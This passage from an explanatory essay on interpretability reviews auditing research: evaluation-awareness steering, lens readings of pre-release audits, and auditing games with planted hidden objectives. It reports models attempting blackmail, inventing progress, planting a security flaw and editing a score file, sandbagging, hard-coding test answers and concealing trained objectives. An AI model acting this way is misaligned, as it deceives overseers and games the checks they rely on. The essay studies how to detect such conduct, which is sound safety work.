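If the runs were independent, all 13 blackmail attempts would fall in the altered group by chance only about once in 10,000 times. Runs of the same version resemble one another, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that. The model still refused in most of the altered runs, often arguing that blackmail is wrong, and the researchers conclude that recognising tests is only one cause of its good behaviour.

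Nanda considers the experiment confounded. Removing the direction for a word makes the model less likely to write it, and a model that never writes "this is a test" may reason differently from then on. The effect could therefore come from the missing sentence rather than from any silent recognition. He still expects some real effect, because the unaltered model never attempted blackmail, even in the roughly 52 of 180 runs where it didn't mention a test. If not mentioning a test were enough to produce blackmail 7 per cent of the time, about four of those runs should have contained an attempt, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2 per cent. But those runs may have differed from the others in other ways too.

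Two further controls would distinguish between the explanations. Forbidding the same 28 tokens in the output while leaving the activations alone would show how much the missing words matter. Removing 28 unrelated directions of similar strength would show the effect of general damage. The researchers used matched disturbances of this kind in their experiments on how Claude describes experiences.

The 7 per cent and the earlier audit's 8 per cent come from different tests, so they shouldn't count as the same measurement even though they are close. The important agreement is that two ways of suppressing recognition in the same model both increased its misbehaviour. This makes it less likely that a peculiarity of one steering vector produced the first result.

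### Internal evidence in pre-release audits

Developers publish system cards that report how they tested a new model and what they found. Evidence from inside the model could improve these assessments because a model's account of itself is unreliable. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one. But its attribution graph showed one path estimating the rough size of the sum and another computing the last digit.

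The steering of Sonnet 4.5 is the clearest case in which internal evidence changed the meaning of a test result. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a smaller one. An automated auditor gave the model invented search results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and released unsafe models. The model ignored them and reported made-up progress in interpretability instead. Applied to the search results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model had taken them for an attempt to manipulate it. Nanda says he would not have thought of this explanation on a first reading. It is less sinister than the one a reader might suspect from the transcript, that the model was protecting Anthropic, but it doesn't excuse the invented progress.

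Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to four episodes from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a security flaw in some software, so it decided to plant one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model switched to this plan, and "fake" before any such word appeared in the text. In another, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but instead edited the file containing the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false numbers.

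These readings fit the conduct, but anyone who read the transcript could already see the planted flaw and the edited file. None of the four accounts describes a verdict that changed because of the lens. To show that such readings improve an assessment, an auditor would have to record her judgement of each episode before and after seeing them, then compare both judgements with independent evidence. She would also need to know how often "fake" or "fraud" appears in them when a model is doing nothing wrong. Nanda expects many false positives and would use the lens to suggest explanations, which he would then test by other means. He looks forward to seeing results from it in future model cards.

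### What outsiders can check

The main obstacle to checking these results is that the lens requires the model's activations and gradients, so nobody outside Anthropic can run it on Claude. Compute is a smaller obstacle. According to Nanda, ten prompts work almost as well as the original 1,000, and his group applied the lens to an open model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight specialised processors. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explanatory article, reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the work does not settle whether models have subjective experience.

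Experiments on open models are therefore an imperfect substitute. A success on Qwen shows that the method works on another model, which supports a general theory but doesn't confirm a particular figure for Claude. A failure is also hard to interpret. Nanda's failure to reproduce planning in verse could mean that Qwen doesn't plan, that he made an error, or that the result in Claude was less solid than it seemed. With Claude's weights, he could have repeated the original experiment first to check whether his procedure worked.

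Anthropic has made some checking possible. It published interactive versions of its attribution graphs, gave Nanda an advance draft and printed its reviewers' objections, although it chose the reviewers. The exchange with Dehaene and Naccache went further, since outsiders proposed experiments that the company then ran. This kind of check would be stricter if the outsiders also set the prompts, the controls and the criterion for failure in advance. They would still have to trust the company to run the experiment as agreed and to report a failure. A scientist may accept this for a finding about verse, which others can look for in open models. The regulator has less reason to, because she is asking about Claude itself and is supposed to be checking the company that answers her.

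## Auditing games that hide a behaviour for investigators to find

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to do something unwanted, and investigators who don't know what it is try to work it out. A regulator who can't check a company's claims about its own model could ask for this kind of demonstration. If the company's investigators say they can detect hidden misbehaviour, somebody else could hide some in a copy of the model and see whether they find it.

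Suppose a colleague at the invented bank secretly trains a copy of the loan model to mark down applicants who have worked abroad. All three readers could accept the search for this bias as a fair test. The scientist gets a hypothesis that can fail, because the investigators may name the wrong bias. The engineer can see whether a tool helps with a job that somebody needs done, and the regulator has a similar job. The investigators don't know the answer, so they can't pick a flattering measure after seeing their results. They also have to reach a correct conclusion about the model, which a convincing picture or a low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee.

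However, the known answer covers less than it does in a network built around a known circuit, because the colleague knows what she trained the model to do but not which components do it.

### A hidden objective and four teams

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known game, in which the model's secret objective was to get high scores from reward models. A reward model is a network that imitates human ratings, and developers use it to score a language model's answers during training. Because the imitation is imperfect, a language model can learn to write what the reward model scores highly instead of what people want.

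Marks and colleagues planted the objective partly with invented documents, then trained the model to conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the fictional background for such documents, in which an Oxford study finds that reward models favour behaviour users dislike, and people share recipes with chocolate where it doesn't belong.

Three of the four teams of human investigators found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that successful teams inspected the features that a sparse autoencoder showed as active. The game also involved several other techniques, such as having the model write the user's next message, which may reveal what it has learned to hide as an assistant. With four teams and several techniques, the result can't show how much the autoencoders contributed.

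People who had played the game could not play it again, because they knew the answer. Anthropic therefore replaced them with AI agents, which can start each attempt without knowing it. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the game in 13 per cent of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas. When Anthropic ran many of them in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. In one successful attempt, an interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent then confirmed it.

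Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning. A search can lead an investigator to the documents from which the model learned its behaviour, but someone who reads them learns only about the data, not the network. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so they might succeed less often on an unfamiliar game.

Investigators did worse in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), where some models deliberately underperformed on tests. They could not identify these models through conversation or other outside access. They did not try sparse autoencoders, because training one for each model would have taken too long. Taylor and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether autoencoders would have helped. They found features that an investigator might have taken as evidence of deliberate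 errors, but the investigators had no original model to compare with. An auditing game therefore also tests whether investigators can use a tool in the time they have.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

A single model with one hidden behaviour is a poor basis for comparing tools. For AuditBench, which first appeared in February 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of an open language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as flattering the user, show up in ordinary conversation, while others, such as favouring Russia's interests, show up only in particular circumstances, in this case discussions of policy.

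The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour and others on 40,000 invented documents describing it. Because the models often disclosed the behaviour when asked, the researchers also trained them not to. The milder method trained a model to copy evasive answers, and the stronger one also penalised disclosure. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing disclosure produced 56 models.

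The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model judged whether any of the guesses was right. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 attempts per set.

Researchers measure a tool's value by its uplift:

uplift = success rate with the tool − success rate without it

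The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts (about 318 of 896) with conversation alone and 58.0 per cent (about 520) with the best tool. The uplift is 22.5 percentage points, or about 200 more successful attempts.

| Tool added to conversation | Success rate | Uplift in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 0 |
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% | 22.5 |
| Writing the user's messages, scaffolded | 53.2% | 17.7 |
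| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% | 16.1 |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% | −1.0 to −0.5 |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% | −4.6 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% | −13.2 |

The three best tools are black-box, meaning they work without access to the model's activations. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside a conversation. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's answer. "Scaffolded" means that a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts for the agent, runs them and returns the results.

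Most of the uplift from text completion came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents. The agent's success rate on these was 86.6 per cent after the milder training against confession and 82.6 per cent after the stronger. Since each of the four kinds of model accounts for a quarter of the attempts, its average on the models that had learned from conversations must be about

(4 × 58.0 − 86.6 − 82.6) / 2 = 31.4 per cent

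A model trained on documents may continue a piece of text by writing another document like them. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the result matches the training format. The tool may therefore be better at recovering planted documents than at finding hidden behaviour in general.

### Where the internal tools helped

AuditBench also tested five white-box tools, which read or change the model's activations. Two were steering vectors, one was a sparse autoencoder, and the other two were the logit lens and an activation oracle. The logit lens converts an activation from the middle of the network into the words the model would favour if that activation came at the end. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

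These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. After the stronger training, they lowered success by 3.5 percentage points on the document-trained models and 3.8 on the conversation-trained ones. Across all 56 models, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

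Steering towards honesty accounts for much of the harm. The other four tools average about 3 points above conversation alone, as calculated from the published figures. Activation oracles and a steering vector derived from forced confessions did best. The autoencoder and the logit lens helped little on any of the four kinds of model.

The autoencoder did make a large difference to one of them, which was sceptical of AI regulation whenever someone raised specific legislation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. It asked about AI policy after seeing active features for AI governance and criticism of government. But it succeeded 14 times with the activation oracle, and 15 times each with scaffolded prefilling and text completion. A scientist may be pleased that the features pointed to the right subject, while an engineer would choose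 one of the cheaper tools that worked better.

None of the internal tools helped with a model that gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model answered people from different companies, and succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the researchers had planted the behaviour.

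### Evidence that the investigator misses

A tool can also reveal the right evidence without improving the agent's success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three reasons for it, including that agents underuse some tools and that the output of others can distract them. In two-thirds of the attempts where plain text completion was available, the agent never used it. Steering models towards honesty often produced false confessions, which the agent pursued instead of the real fault.

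The agent may also fail to turn evidence into a hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The autoencoder showed directly relevant features, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

Uplift therefore depends on the investigator as well as the tool. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve, so an autoencoder that gives no uplift today could give some next year without any change to it. This isn't a problem for an engineer, who has to work with the investigators she has, but a scientist who wants to know whether the autoencoder describes the model correctly would learn more from studying its features.

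Another weakness of the scoring is that the agent gets ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones, so it could succeed on some models just by listing common faults such as flattery and self-promotion. Testing an agent that has to guess without seeing the model would show how often this happens. All 56 models also have a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often an investigator would wrongly flag a model without one. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included harmless models in a test of Anthropic's pre-release audits. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models, though the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their behaviour.

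### Traces left by the planting

The main objection to auditing games is that planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, or may leave different traces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, give strong evidence for it. They took 33 models with planted properties and compared each with the model it had been before. For each of the first five tokens of a text, they calculated

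δ = activation after planting − activation before planting

and averaged the result over 10,000 ordinary texts that had nothing to do with the planted property. If planting had changed only the model's behaviour in the relevant situations, the average should have contained little information about it. But in a model trained on false facts about baking, δ pointed to words about cookery. When the researchers added δ to the activations while the model answered unrelated requests, it wrote about cakes.

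An agent given these results was more than twice as good at naming the general aim of the training as agents that could only question the model, and over 30 times better at naming details. Minder and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted, learning to represent the subject slightly all the time because every training example concerned it. When they mixed unrelated text into the training data, most of the trace disappeared.

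Szablewski and colleagues studied how much the method of planting a quirk affects how easily it is found. They trained 61 small models to believe false facts about cakes, prefer Italian food or bring up submarines in military discussions. Quirks that appear more often are easier to find, so they adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then gave an activation oracle the differences between each model and its original, and measured how often an investigator could name the quirk from the oracle's answers.

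The researchers taught some models a quirk using pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. Developers use such pairs in ordinary training, and in the most realistic version the researchers built the quirk into that original stage. They also trained 96 "student" models only to copy conversations from a "teacher" model that had the quirk.

| How the model acquired its quirk | Quirk correctly named |
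|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, built into the original stage | 10.8% |
| Copied from a teacher, all students | 16.3% |
| Copied from a teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Copied from a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Copied from a teacher trained on pairs of answers | 5.6% |

The students may be harder to interpret because they were trained only on their teachers' ordinary writing, not on the artificial data. Mixing in unrelated data hid the quirk less effectively than Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons with the oracle, it made the quirk harder to find in two and easier in two, and it made little difference in the other four.

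These models are small and their quirks are harmless and planted, so the study doesn't show how easy natural misbehaviour would be to find. It does show that a high score in one game may depend on how the organisers trained the model, even when the behaviour is the same. The AuditBench results also suggest this. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of attempts on the easiest kind of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, though the researchers had not matched how strongly the models showed their hidden behaviours.

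Planting a behaviour can also change a model in unintended ways. In an earlier version of AuditBench, an error in the training data caused many of the models trained more strongly against confessing to add an invented user reply to their answers. An investigator could have noticed from this that something was wrong with a model without learning anything about its hidden behaviour. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

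### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

One reply to the objection is to study behaviour that nobody planted. The true cause is then unknown, but researchers can still test whether a proposed cause predicts what the model does. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues built an automated procedure for this in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026). In it, a language model reads another model's answers to real users, looks for something unexpected, and edits the user's request to find out what causes it.

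In one case, the open model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Given 10 and 2, the function returns a whole number from 2 to 11, because it picks one from 0 to 9 and adds 2. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, typically giving 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, so the original names had caused it.

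The researchers turned such experiments into a test for interpretability tools. Claude Opus 4.8 reads the conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurs. The correct answer is yes if the rate changed by at least 50 percentage points and no if it changed by 15 or less. Cases in between don't count. Claude works either from the conversation alone or with up to five uses of a tool that reads Gemma's activations. The tools are an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in ordinary sentences.

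The table gives AUC scores for 1,294 proposed edits. The researchers repeated the test with two other predictors.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

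None of the tools improved performance. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and when the researchers varied how many times the tools could be used. Some of the researchers had helped develop the activation oracle and the natural-language autoencoder, so they had little reason to want this outcome.

The natural-language autoencoder made the predictor more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74 to 81 per cent on edits that had no effect, but fell from 73 to 63 per cent on edits that changed the behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but the researchers found a statement that one caused the other for only three of 479 edits that changed the behaviour.

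Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why similar tools had done better in auditing games. A planted behaviour often appears in the activations as a concept that the context doesn't explain. If a model is hiding a secret word, for example, an investigator can look for an active concept that nobody has mentioned. In the randomNum case, the cause was visible in the request, and the predictor needed to know whether it mattered.

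But the comparison changes two things at once, and either could explain the difference in results. In the auditing games, the behaviour was planted and the task was to identify it. In the new test, the behaviour is natural and already named, and the task is to identify its cause. Running the same prediction test on planted behaviours would separate the effects of the two changes. The contrast is also weak for sparse autoencoders, which gave little benefit in AuditBench even though all the behaviours there were planted.

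The study also did not test steering or patching. The predictor could not intervene on the model, because editing the request would have given it the answer. The researchers kept only behaviours with a fairly clear cause that they could test by changing the request. Anyone with access to the model can run that test without an interpretability tool. Cases where no such test exists, such as whether a model silently recognised that it was being evaluated, are harder. Karvonen and colleagues are extrapolating when they regard their result as negative evidence about these cases too.

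Another possible objection is that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, and this test supplies the hypothesis in advance. Karvonen and colleagues respond with four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three in at least 60 per cent of attempts. One of the four was planning in verse, which researchers had already reported in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the models may have remembered it. The experiment still suggests that for a known behaviour, thinking of the right explanation is often easier than showing that it is right.

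### Finding a behaviour and understanding it

Suppose an investigator at the bank has the altered loan model continue an internal memo, and it writes that applicants with foreign employment should score lower. He tests a few pairs of applications, confirms the bias and wins the game. His method doesn't depend on any knowledge of what happens inside a network. He can't say which components carry the bias or whether removing them would also affect applicants who studied abroad.

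Finding the hidden behaviour with an internal tool shows somewhat more. If an autoencoder feature for foreign employment led an investigator to the bias, the model's activations contained a readable sign of it. But that sign may be a by-product of how the bias was planted. The agent that found the scepticism about AI regulation also still had to confirm it by asking questions.

To test understanding, the game would have to continue after the investigator names the behaviour. He could predict the model's decisions on a hundred new applications, including near misses such as a holiday abroad or a foreign employer with a local office. This would test what he knows about the behaviour's causes, much as Karvonen and colleagues' procedure does. To show that he understood the mechanism, he would also have to predict what happens when the engineer ablates a particular component, which he might fail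 to do even if he had predicted the decisions well.

The regulator may not need him to understand the mechanism if he can reliably detect the bias. Her difficulty is knowing what to conclude when he finds nothing. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that a model hides something, and that her investigator never accuses an innocent model. If he finds hidden behaviour 86.6 per cent of the time, the best rate for text completion in AuditBench, an unsuccessful search lowers the probability from 50 per cent to

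0.134 / (0.134 + 1) ≈ 12 per cent

Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of having a hidden behaviour, and an investigator who never reports one falsely would find it 22.2 per cent of the time, the average for the hardest models. If the investigator finds nothing, the probability that the behaviour is there falls only to 0.778 / 1.778, or about 44 per cent. That detection rate may not apply to a behaviour that nobody planted.
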